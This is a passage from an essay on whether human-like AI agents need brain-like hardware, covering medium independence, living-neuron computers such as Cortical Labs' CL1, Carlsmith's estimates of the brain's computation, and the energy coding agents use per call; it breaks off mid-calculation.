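The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that the brain computes and that computation is medium-independent. His main evidence is that the rate and timing of spikes matter in much the same way throughout the nervous system, whether the signal comes from the eyes, ears or skin. A silicon circuit could produce the same rates and timings. He also cites the success of artificial networks as models of the visual system.

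Piccinini and his coauthor Neal Anderson accept that every particular implementation of a computation depends on its material, which determines its speed, its energy use and how its parts fit together. They think Chirimuuta has shown only this about the brain. The same computation could still run on another material, just as a sum comes out the same on paper and on a calculator.

Zoe Drayson, another philosopher, defends a similar position. On her account, to compute is to implement a formal system, an abstract set of rules for manipulating symbols. Neural tissue has to conduct electricity to do this, but the rules don't refer to electricity, so the computation is as medium-independent in a brain as in a laptop.

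Chirimuuta questions whether the brain implements a formal system, since, unlike a digital computer, it wasn't designed to carry out formal rules. A neuroscientist's model is abstract because it leaves out details of a real brain, which doesn't prove that the brain contains a mathematical system that could run on other hardware. Williams, in *Two senses of medium independence*, draws the same distinction between leaving out details and describing a purely mathematical object, and asks philosophers to say which they mean.

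Chirimuuta's better reply is that even if Piccinini and Drayson are right, it would make little practical difference. Nobody would run the brain's computation in silicon if it took "a data centre the size of Asia". Conversely, even if some of the brain's computations depend on neurotransmitters, engineers may find a different process that gives an agent the abilities it needs.

The answer may also depend on the ability. In a talk included in *The Bases of Cognition* (Krickel, Coelho Mollo and Adolfi, 2026), Coelho Mollo suggests that looking for a single answer for all of cognition may be a mistake. An explanation of how someone plans a route could reasonably leave out the material, but an explanation of how a drug changes their mood would have to include it.

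### Does an efficient brain imply an unaffordable machine?

The main weakness of Chirimuuta's argument is the step from efficiency to feasibility. If the brain makes very good use of its material, a copy of its processes in another material will probably need more energy. Whether the copy is feasible depends on how much more, which the argument doesn't establish.

The estimates below use the earlier data-centre figures to show what different penalties would mean for a machine that matched one 20-watt brain. They assume that electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

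| Energy use relative to the brain | Power | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 20 kilowatts | $26,000 |
| 1 million times | 20 megawatts | $26 million |
| 50 million times | 1 gigawatt | $1.3 billion |

A machine that drew a thousand times as much power as the brain would need 20 kilowatts, and its electricity would cost less than many people's salaries. That is enough power for about 11 H100s, including cooling and other equipment, and the chips would cost roughly $300,000. At a million times the brain's power, or 20 megawatts, a company might build a few machines for very valuable work. At 50 million times, or 1 gigawatt, the largest data centres now under development could still power one machine, though hardly anyone would have a use for it.

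A thousandfold penalty would therefore leave human-like machines practical in data centres but not in robots that carry all their own computing hardware. Chirimuuta's general conclusion requires a much larger penalty. She acknowledges that somebody still has to estimate how much computation simulating both the chemical and electrical signals in a neural circuit would take. Until then, she says, we can't tell whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or a demand for resources on a cosmic scale.

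The penalty for modelling the brain's chemistry depends mostly on the level of detail. The simplified neurons on most event-driven chips already represent a membrane full of ion channels by a single voltage, and a model could represent a chemical's concentration by a single number too. Suppose a synapse receives ten spikes a second. Tracking ten chemicals there and updating each ten times a second would add 100 updates to the original ten. This would take eleven times the work and some extra memory, but far less computation than simulating molecules. Chirimuuta could still be right if the brain's abilities depend on finer chemical detail than such a model captures. Her evolutionary argument gives some reason to expect this, but it doesn't establish how fine the detail has to be.

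A second problem is that an ability can exist without the process that evolution used to produce it. In the story about the sheep, the code doesn't work with goats, but the sender could convey the same message by telephone. The telephone makes no use of nearly all the physical properties of its wires, yet it works much better than either animal. Evolution had only cells from which to build thinking, whereas engineers can use other materials and methods and have far more energy available.

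Chirimuuta could answer that some human abilities aren't like messages, because the process is part of the ability. This is reasonable for consciousness, since a machine that only behaved the same way might lack what we care about. It is much less convincing for agency, because a machine that pursues a goal for a month, notices its mistakes and changes course has agency whatever process it uses.

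The resources that digital computers "waste" also make possible the copying, backups and shared safety tests that mortal chips would give up. Evolution had no mechanism for copying an adult brain, so spending resources on this kind of portability would have brought no advantage.

### What living neurons have done so far

Chirimuuta writes that neuromorphic engineering hasn't yet explored living neural tissue, but a few companies are computing with it. In 2021, the Melbourne company Cortical Labs grew neurons on a chip and connected them to a computer running the video game Pong. The neurons gradually learned to sense the position of the ball and move the paddle. The experiment used 800,000 cells, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026).

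The company now sells the CL1, a computer with human neurons growing on a silicon chip. It costs $35,000, more than an H100 cost in 2025. TechSpot's headline refers to a demonstration with the 1990s shooting game Doom, which is a more complicated environment than Pong. Both games give the neurons a narrow task with quick feedback, which is much simpler than choosing among goals or carrying out a plan over several days.

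In August 2026, Cortical Labs and its partners switched on a rack of 20 CL1s at the National University of Singapore. A site in Melbourne already runs 120. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) reports that each unit holds about 200,000 neurons and keeps them alive for six months. The Singapore rack would then hold 4 million neurons, but IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports 16 million, or 800,000 per unit.

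The partners hope that neurons can take over part of AI's workload for much less power. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) gives the company's figure of about 25 watts per CL1 unit, slightly more than a human brain uses. With 200,000 neurons per unit, that is 125 microwatts per neuron. A brain with 100 billion neurons uses about 0.0002 microwatts for each, so the CL1 draws roughly 600,000 times as much per neuron. With 800,000 neurons per unit, the ratio would still be about 150,000. At 125 microwatts per neuron, a system with as many neurons as a brain would draw 12.5 megawatts.

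The comparison shows that using living neurons doesn't by itself make a system as efficient as the brain. It is a little unfair to the CL1, because a larger system could spread the power for its electronics and life support over more cells. Nexithon Technologies notes that no published benchmark supports the energy claim. A useful benchmark would compare the whole CL1 with a small digital chip on the same task, and a cheap digital chip can play Pong on very little power.

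The Biological Computing Company (TBC), a San Francisco startup that has raised $25 million, uses living neurons mainly to find ideas for software. GamesBeat's *How The Biological Computing Co. will speed AI processing* describes cultures of about 100,000 rat or human cells on a grid of 4,096 electrodes. Researchers turn an image or video into a pattern of electrical pulses, send it to the cells and record the response. They then use a mathematical model of the response to design components and learning rules for ordinary AI models. TBC says one such method doubled how far a leading video-generation model could continue a video.

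TBC's customers therefore receive software that contains no living cells. Its chief executive, Alex Ksendzovsky, expects it will be another five to ten years before neurons respond to new data in real time as part of a working AI system. TBC is also experimenting with *organoids*, three-dimensional clusters of cells that reproduce some of the brain's structure and may be closer to brain tissue than a flat culture is.

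Keeping the cells alive takes constant care. TBC's cultures live in an incubator with a controlled level of carbon dioxide, and the recording equipment keeps them at about 37 degrees Celsius. The cells feed on a liquid containing sugar and proteins. Staff replace this liquid by hand a couple of times a week to remove waste. Most cultures survive for six months to a year, and some longer. A laboratory can manage this upkeep, but it would be a considerable burden for a mobile robot.

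More cells alone won't turn these cultures into agents. A CL1 has hundreds of times as many neurons as the roundworm *C. elegans*, yet only the worm can survive on its own. The worm's neurons have an evolved arrangement and a body to control, both of which a culture lacks. Cultured neurons may also differ chemically from those in a brain. Cao points out that neurons separated from tissue and grown in a dish develop unusual sets of receptors because they encounter different growth factors. Even living neurons may therefore lack some of the chemistry that, she argues, makes the brain hard to copy.

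A lifespan of six months to a year is long enough for continuous operation as defined here, but replacing the culture is a problem for any agent that learns. The electrodes record the neurons' activity, not the strength of every connection between them, so an operator couldn't simply copy what an old culture had learned into a new one. The operator would have to train each replacement before the previous culture died.

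## How much computation a brain performs

Plausible estimates of the computation needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of a hundred million. The low end, 10¹³ FLOP/s, is 1% of the rated speed of one H100, so if it is right, today's chips already have far more raw speed than a human-like agent needs. The high end, 10²¹ FLOP/s, would take a million H100s, about two-thirds of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and would make the case for a more efficient kind of chip much stronger.

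*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough study of the question. Joseph Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software.

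That differs from asking how many FLOP/s the brain "really" performs. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge out of bricks when the only existing bridge is steel. An engineer could work out how many bricks would be enough to do the steel's job, though a cleverer design might need fewer. But it makes no sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge contains.

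Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computation a brain performs. The mechanistic method counts signals in the brain, and the functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose work a computer can imitate. The limit method starts from the energy that physics requires for computing, and the communication method compares how fast brains and computers move data.

| Method | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
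|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from Moravec's retina estimate | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, from neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, from image recognition | 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ |
| Limit (an upper bound) | 10¹⁹ to 7×10²¹ |
| Communication, from a comparison with a GPU | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication, from a comparison with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ |

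### Counting spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method. It assumes that a cell affects what the brain does only through the signals it sends to other cells, so a model can leave out anything inside the cell that doesn't change those signals.

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, which is less often than many earlier estimates assumed. At that rate, the brain's synapses receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second. The simplest model needs about one FLOP per spike received, to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike in case real synapses do something more complicated, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

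Computing whether each neuron fires also takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, assuming 10¹¹ neurons at between 100 and a million FLOP/s each. The top of the range is enough to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, a level of detail that Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary. A simpler model that reproduces most of the same firing patterns would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

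The amount of computation needed for learning is less certain because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Some proposed mechanisms need relatively little. Backpropagation would roughly double the computation, since the backward pass through a network takes about as much as the forward pass. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to recent spikes need three to five FLOP per change. The growth of new connections adds very little because it is so slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the spines on which many synapses sit appear or disappear in two weeks. But a synapse's state may include more than its current strength. If each synapse had ten hidden variables that changed 100 times a second, 10¹⁴ synapses would need 10¹⁷ updates a second for learning alone.

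Carlsmith expects the brain's other signals, including those from glial cells and slowly spreading chemicals, to add little computation because most are slower than spikes or less precisely targeted. Rosa Cao, one of the experts he consulted, treats the molecular detail of neurons as much more important in her own work. If she is right, the assumption behind his method is wrong.

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained a deep neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. Running one such network for each of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons would take 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this limited weight, partly because the researchers wanted to predict individual spikes and voltages very precisely, and the brain's abilities may not depend on that precision.

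The figure could also be below 10¹³ FLOP/s. Neurons are noisy and many do similar jobs, so a model may not need all of them. Counting a machine's parts also tends to overstate its computation. Carlsmith says an estimate based on a computer's individual transistors would be well above its actual FLOP/s. He finds these reasons more convincing than the arguments for going above 10¹⁷.

### Scaling up from the eye

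The functional method estimates the brain's computation from what a piece of it achieves, which avoids questions about neurons. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, applied it to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina sends its results through about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that it detects edges and motion, and allowed ten detections a second per fibre and 100 calculations per detection, for a total of 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the whole brain would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

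The retina does more than Moravec assumed. For example, it anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output more fully need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Nobody has shown that the networks have to be that large, so they may use more computation than the retina's task requires.

Carlsmith also based an estimate on image recognition. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, uses 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, he assumes that fully human recognition would take 100 times as much computation, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons. On these assumptions, the whole brain would need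 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

He calls these inputs "very made-up", and compares the second to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The estimate also depends heavily on the task chosen. A network that finds and labels several objects in a picture used 300 times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-B2, while Eric Drexler's 2019 estimate, based on speech recognition, was only 10¹² FLOP/s for a whole brain. The functional method therefore provides a rough check on the mechanistic range but can't narrow it.

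### What physics allows on 20 watts

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, known as the *Landauer limit*. Before an erasure, a bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has one fixed value. The computer now has fewer possible states, so by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must gain at least as many, which requires giving off heat. The minimum heat per bit is

E = k · T · ln 2

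Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. The brain operates at about 310 kelvin (37 degrees Celsius), so E is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing 20 joules per second by this figure gives a maximum of about 7×10²¹ bit erasures per second.

Converting bits to FLOP depends on how many bits each operation erases. Adding 58 and 23 gives 81, but nobody can recover the 58 and the 23 from the 81 alone. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit number therefore erases at least eight bits. A computer working at the Landauer limit on 20 watts could do at most about 9×10²⁰ such operations per second. Real digital multipliers also discard many intermediate results. An efficient design erases about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹ per second.

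These limits apply to a computer that performs ordinary FLOP, and the brain might not work that way. In theory, a machine can carry out any calculation while erasing almost no information, by keeping enough of it to run each step backwards. If the brain did this, imitating it with ordinary arithmetic could take more than 7×10²¹ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith doubts that the brain computes as much as the Landauer limit allows, because it spends far more energy on its signals than the limit requires. One spike in the cortex uses 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT, and even one ATP molecule releases about 25 kT. The brain uses at most about 2×10²⁰ ATP molecules a second. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to the project, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would put the total below 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. This argument rests on a judgement about biology rather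 than a law of physics, but it is a more persuasive reason than the Landauer limit to doubt the very high estimates.

### Comparing communication

Computing units are useless if data can't reach them, so a well-designed machine should have communication in proportion to its computation. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain moves 10¹¹ bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ across longer distances. NVIDIA's V100, a GPU from 2017, moves 10¹² bytes a second to and from its memory and 3×10¹¹ to other chips. If the V100 communicates at least as much as the brain, the simplest guess is that it also computes at least as much, which would put the brain at the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

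The same reasoning gives a very different answer for memory. If each synapse stores one byte, the brain has the same memory capacity as 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3×10¹⁷ to 3×10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

AI Impacts, a research group, instead used a test that measures how many links per second a computer can follow through a large random network. It treated each spike arriving at a synapse as one link followed. Supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP for each link, so the brain would need 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is at least a hundred times the figure from the V100 comparison. Carlsmith didn't check either estimate in detail, and their large disagreement is a good reason not to rely on them.

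### One GPU's arithmetic, a thousand GPUs' memory

Carlsmith's personal judgement is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is an under 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

An H100 is rated at almost exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so on Carlsmith's estimate a single chip can probably do enough arithmetic for a human-like agent. Carlsmith left out memory by assuming that the computer always had enough. If an agent needed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, its weights would take up 100 terabytes, or the memory of 1,250 H100s. Such an agent would be expensive, but a data centre could easily run it.

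### Where the brain's energy goes

The brain uses 20% of the body's resting energy, ten times its share of body weight, and up to half in early childhood, according to Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) in *The metabolic costs of cognition*. It stores hardly any energy. An estimated 400 miles of tiny blood vessels keep it supplied with glucose and oxygen (Quanta Magazine, *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think*, 2025).

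Jamadar and colleagues find that goal-directed thinking uses only about 5% more energy than rest, or roughly one extra watt. The brain therefore runs at nearly full power all day, even though its individual neurons fire rarely, which makes it a poor example of a machine that saves energy by switching off between tasks.

Much of the brain's energy goes to things other than signalling. In grey matter, which contains most of the synapses, signalling uses about 70% of the energy: 49% for passing signals across synapses, 9% for spikes and the rest for related chemistry. The other 30% or so mainly keeps neurons charged and ready to fire, and maintains the cells. In white matter, the long-distance wiring, signalling uses only 18%.

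*Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) estimates that computation in the cortex uses 0.1 watts, while long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much. The exact numbers are uncertain. An earlier version of the work, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), estimated twice as much power for computation, with communication using just over 20 times that amount.

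The result depends on what counts as computation. *Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021), a commentary on Levy and Calvert's study, explains that communication carries information from one place to another unchanged, as the optic nerve does, while computation turns inputs into a different output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as computing an estimate of something from its inputs, and they count the release of neurotransmitters as communication. Carlsmith's mechanistic method instead treats a spike's arrival at a synapse as the basic unit of computing. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s therefore can't be divided by Levy and Calvert's 0.1 watts to conclude that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per joule.

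Chips have a similar problem, known as the memory wall. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites a ratio of about 64,000 between the energy for fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory and the energy for adding them. This ratio is far higher than those for GPUs, mainly because a simple addition uses so little energy.

Levy and Calvert's finding supports the neuromorphic emphasis on short wires but also suggests a limit to what short wires can achieve. The brain keeps its memory in the synapses, where it computes, and still uses far more energy for communication than for computation. An agent has to combine information from many places, so some of that information has to be sent between them.

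### Operations per joule

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range, a brain running on 20 watts performs 5×10¹³ operations per joule. An H100, rated at 989×10¹² FLOP/s on 700 watts, performs 1.4×10¹² per joule, so the brain is about 35 times as efficient. If chip efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, chips will match the brain about 11 years after the H100. The brain is about 22 times as efficient as the newer B200.

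| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | Operations per joule | Comparison with an H100's rating | Time to close the gap at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5×10¹¹ | H100 2.8 times as efficient | None |
| 10¹⁵ | 5×10¹³ | Brain 35 times as efficient | 11 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 5×10¹⁵ | Brain 3,500 times as efficient | 24 years |

The common claim that the brain is vastly more efficient than a computer therefore depends on how much computation the brain performs, which is unknown. If the lowest estimates are right, chips became more efficient than the brain some time ago. If the highest are right, chips would need more than two decades of steady improvement to catch up, and they might run into physical obstacles first.

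Chips run slower in use than their rated speeds. NVIDIA's rating for the H100 is its speed when its arithmetic units never wait for data. Training runs typically reach about 40% of that, which raises the brain's efficiency advantage from 35-fold to 88-fold. The chip falls much further below its rating when it runs an agent for one user. Its memory delivers 3.35×10¹² bytes a second, so at one operation per byte it reaches only about 0.34% of its rating. If it still drew its full 700 watts, the brain would be about 10,400 times as efficient. An H100 draws less power when much of it is idle, so the true gap would be smaller.

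The rating also includes multiplications by zero, whereas Carlsmith's figure for the brain counts only the spikes that arrive at synapses and omits the far more numerous moments when no spike arrives.

Other adjustments favour the chip. A synapse stores at least 4.7 bits by one estimate, so 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed, might be precise enough. The brain's 20 watts also exclude the rest of the body. A person at rest uses about 100 watts, while an H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment needs about 1,750. Counting both overheads reduces the brain's advantage from 35 times to 18.

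A data centre could easily supply the 200 kilowatts or so that a 10,000-fold gap would require, but even a 35-fold gap is a serious problem for a robot that carries its own battery.

Hardware could become more energy-efficient than the brain. *Brain Efficiency* points out that if brains fall a million times short of the practical physical limits, hardware has roughly that much room left to improve. Levy and Calvert find that a neuron's computation uses 10⁸ times as much energy per bit as the minimum given by the simplest physical analysis. Hardware could surpass the brain even if engineers never get close to that minimum.

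### Could one gaming PC be enough?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the amount of computation the brain performs is at the low end of the range of estimates. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an NVIDIA RTX 4090 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. The estimate is for running such an AI, not training it, and assumes researchers have had about three years to refine the software after learning how to build it.

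Byrnes uses Carlsmith's mechanistic method with lower values of 10¹⁴ synapses, firing rates closer to 0.1 per second and one FLOP per spike. He also argues that good software wouldn't imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly orders of magnitude faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes thinks that avoiding this kind of simulation could reduce the computation needed by a factor of perhaps 100. He therefore regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. That is slightly more than the 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s an RTX 4090 performs.

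For example, the Super Nintendo, a games console released in 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce its circuits perfectly in software struggled to make the games run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which has a thousand times the clock speed. Programs that reproduced the games well enough to play had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

Memory is the weaker part of the argument. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes of useful information, equivalent to saving 100 bits a second for 25 years. The RTX 4090 could read that much from its memory 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the figure to 100 gigabytes after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That would not fit in the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes stood by his headline estimate.

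Byrnes reports that Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, objects that a compressed memory takes more computation to use, so a computer may need something closer to the brain's full set of synapses. If it does, the RTX 4090's rated speed is nearly irrelevant, because the card reaches that speed only when it multiplies full blocks of numbers, while at any moment most of the brain's synapses are silent and most pairs of neurons are unconnected.

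A GPU could handle this in two ways, both inefficient. It could fill in the missing connections with zeros and process everything. If a tenth of the possible local connections exist, 10¹⁴ synapses become a table of 10¹⁵ entries, and processing it 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 1,200 cards. Or it could fetch only the weights that receive spikes. At one byte each, fetching 10¹⁴ weights a second takes 100 times the card's memory bandwidth of 10¹² bytes a second. Either way, storing 100 terabytes of weights would take more than 4,000 cards.

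Event-driven chips suit this workload better. Hala Point can process 3.8×10¹⁴ synapses a second, which by this count is more than a brain needs. But it stores only 128 billion synapses, about a thousandth of the brain's 10¹⁴. Storing all 10¹⁴ would take about 780 such machines and up to 2 megawatts, so limited storage would keep even this hardware far above the brain's 20 watts.

Byrnes replies that the brain's enormous number of synapses doesn't seem to let it do more thinking per operation. By his rough count, one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3×10¹¹ FLOP. If the cortex performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in total and a tenth of it handles similar material, that tenth uses 3×10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought, ten times as much as the GPT-3 pass. This comparison is reasonable evidence that software can handle language without copying the brain's wiring, but a pass through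 GPT-3 may accomplish much less than a human thought.

The objection holds against a plan to run a copy of the brain's network on a gaming card, but it doesn't refute Byrnes, whose claim is about an algorithm that nobody has found. He says that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with much larger computers. Today's developers may already be doing this, since they run their best agents on servers full of GPUs.

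### Forecasts built on brain estimates

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used such numbers to predict when AI would match people. In 1998 Moravec estimated that matching a brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second and predicted that cheap computers would reach this speed in the 2020s. The RTX 4090, released in 2022, comes very close. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used a figure of about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and predicted human-level AI by 2029.

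Forecasts of the energy required have been less accurate. In *You're a Dim Bulb*, Zimmer (2006) reports a claim by the Stanford engineer Kwabena Boahen that a computer as powerful as the brain, at 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second, would need a gigawatt. Ten H100s are now rated at a combined 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and draw 7 kilowatts, about 140,000 times less.

Moravec was right about the hardware, but its arrival date was a poor guide to when AI would match people. He had argued that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". By 2020, a V100 costing about $10,000 performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer performed 4×10¹⁷, hundreds of times Carlsmith's best guess for a brain. Nobody could make either act like a person. Software turned out to be the harder part, as Moravec and Kurzweil both knew it might.

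Open Philanthropy commissioned Carlsmith's numbers for use in forecasting, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra used them in 2020 to estimate when developers could afford to *train* a transformative AI, one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Her approach improved on earlier forecasts by considering training, which turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Cotra's median date was 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later. Other defensible inputs to the same model gave dates in the 2020s. In early 2023, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s for running a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration, more than 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound.

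Comparisons between brains and AI models are also least reliable for training. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. A recent frontier training run uses around 10²⁶, about 100 times as much, yet the resulting models still fall short of a good employee at open-ended work. Byrnes contrasts the computation needed for learning with that needed for a year of work. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the adult's work, while Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy put the same ratio for AI models at several hundred million. The difference has no settled explanation, but it suggests that the brain's greatest advantage may be how much it learns from each operation, which FLOP/s doesn't measure.

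## The energy an agent uses when it works all day

The energy an agent uses in a day depends on how often it calls its model and how much text the model processes each time, as well as on how many operations the chip performs per joule. Current coding agents seem to use most of their energy processing the same text again.

### One step of an agent's work

A coding agent works in a loop. Its software sends the model the conversation so far, and the model replies with a command, such as one to open a file. The software runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, found that Claude Code sends almost 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before the user has typed anything. A request as short as "Familiarize yourself, please!" leads to five or ten calls to the model.

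*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) splits the energy of an agent's call to a language model into its parts. The paper fits a formula to measurements of 13 models on H100s, then applies the formula to the median request to GitHub Copilot's coding agent, as if the small model Llama 3.1 8B had handled it. The request has a context of 68,000 tokens, the KV cache already holds results for 63,000 of them, and the model writes 247 new tokens.

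The model first processes the 5,000 tokens that aren't in the cache, for example a file the agent has just opened. It handles them in parallel and adds their results to the cache. This stage, called *prefill*, takes 89 joules. Then the model writes its reply one token at a time, and the chip reads the entire cache for each token. These reads take 574 joules over the whole reply. The rest of the work on the reply takes 6 joules, so the call uses 669 joules in total.

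The figure of 6 joules applies only if the chip is serving many requests at once. For a single user, reading the weights takes about 1.5 joules per token by the earlier estimate, or 370 joules for this reply. Batching divides that energy among all the users, but each user's cache still has to be read separately.

Without a stored cache, the model would have to process all 68,000 tokens again, and the call would use 1,788 joules. Caching therefore saves a lot of energy, but a longer context still raises the energy needed for each output token, from 0.2 joules at 5,000 tokens to 2.35 joules at 68,000.

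While the agent's command runs, the GPU has no work to do for that agent, though in a data centre it can serve other users. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured power use when there are no other users. The researchers ran a coding agent on a server with two Blackwell GPUs, using Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. Together, the GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model was working and about 150 while a command ran. The rest of the server drew power throughout, partly because its ordinary processors were running the commands. The whole server averaged 1,406 watts, and the GPUs accounted for only 56% of that.

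### Why long runs cost more

Each step makes the next one more expensive. As *FlowPlan* (2026) explains, an agent's token use grows with both the number of calls and the amount of context the model goes through at each call. If the context starts at c tokens and every step adds a more, the model goes through a total of

n · c + a · n(n − 1)/2

tokens of context in n steps. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step. In 100 steps the model goes through about 7 million tokens. In 200 steps it goes through about 24 million, so a run that is twice as long costs about 3.4 times as much to read. If the agent cleared its context halfway and started again from 20,000 tokens, the total would be 14 million.

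Much of the text that accumulates in an agent's context was written by other people. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) finds that commands for reading files account for 76% of a coding agent's tokens, far more than editing files or running programs. A file the agent opened in the morning to check one line may still be in the context in the afternoon. New text also takes more energy to process as the input gets longer. *The Real Cost of Context* (Krupp and Calatrava-Nicolas, 2026) finds that part of the energy for prefill grows with the square of the input length, because the model relates every token to all the earlier ones.

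*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) followed one engineer's use of Claude Code for ten weeks. In the first tenth of a session, the average call read 70,000 tokens from the cache. In the last tenth, it read 372,000, or 5.3 times as many. Within a single task, the number grew only 1.4-fold, so most of what the model reread came from earlier tasks. The paper estimates that starting every task with an empty context would have cut energy use by 61%. The real saving would be smaller, since the agent would sometimes have to look things up again.

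An agent that runs continuously can't let its context grow like this for weeks. Apart from the energy this would use, the agent would run out of space. It has to summarise what it has done, or write it to files and start afresh, as the copies of Claude in the Bun project did.

### 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks

Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist who works at the payments company Stripe, calculated the energy used by his own Claude Code sessions between 31 May and 25 July 2026. He reports in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* that he typed 1,138 prompts, about 20 a day. These led to just over 14,000 model calls, or 12 per prompt, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were cache reads, and only 0.4% were text the model wrote.

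The token counts are reliable because Claude Code records the exact numbers for every call. But the log repeats the same figures on several lines, so adding up every line would have given a total 2.2 times too high.

Hausfather estimates that this work used 170 kilowatt-hours of data-centre electricity, with a range of 70 to 330. That averages about 150 watt-hours per prompt and 3.0 kilowatt-hours per day. The heaviest day, when several agents worked in parallel on a large geographical analysis, used an estimated 11 kilowatt-hours.

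### From tokens to watt-hours

Anthropic hasn't published how much energy its models use per token, so Hausfather had to borrow the conversion from elsewhere. One set of factors comes from Watershed, a company that makes carbon-accounting software, in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026). It allows 0.32 watt-hours for 1,000 tokens of input and 0.96 for 1,000 tokens of output. Hausfather assumed that a cached token takes 10% as much energy as a new one, because AI companies charge about 10% as much for it. With rounded token counts, the calculation looks like this:

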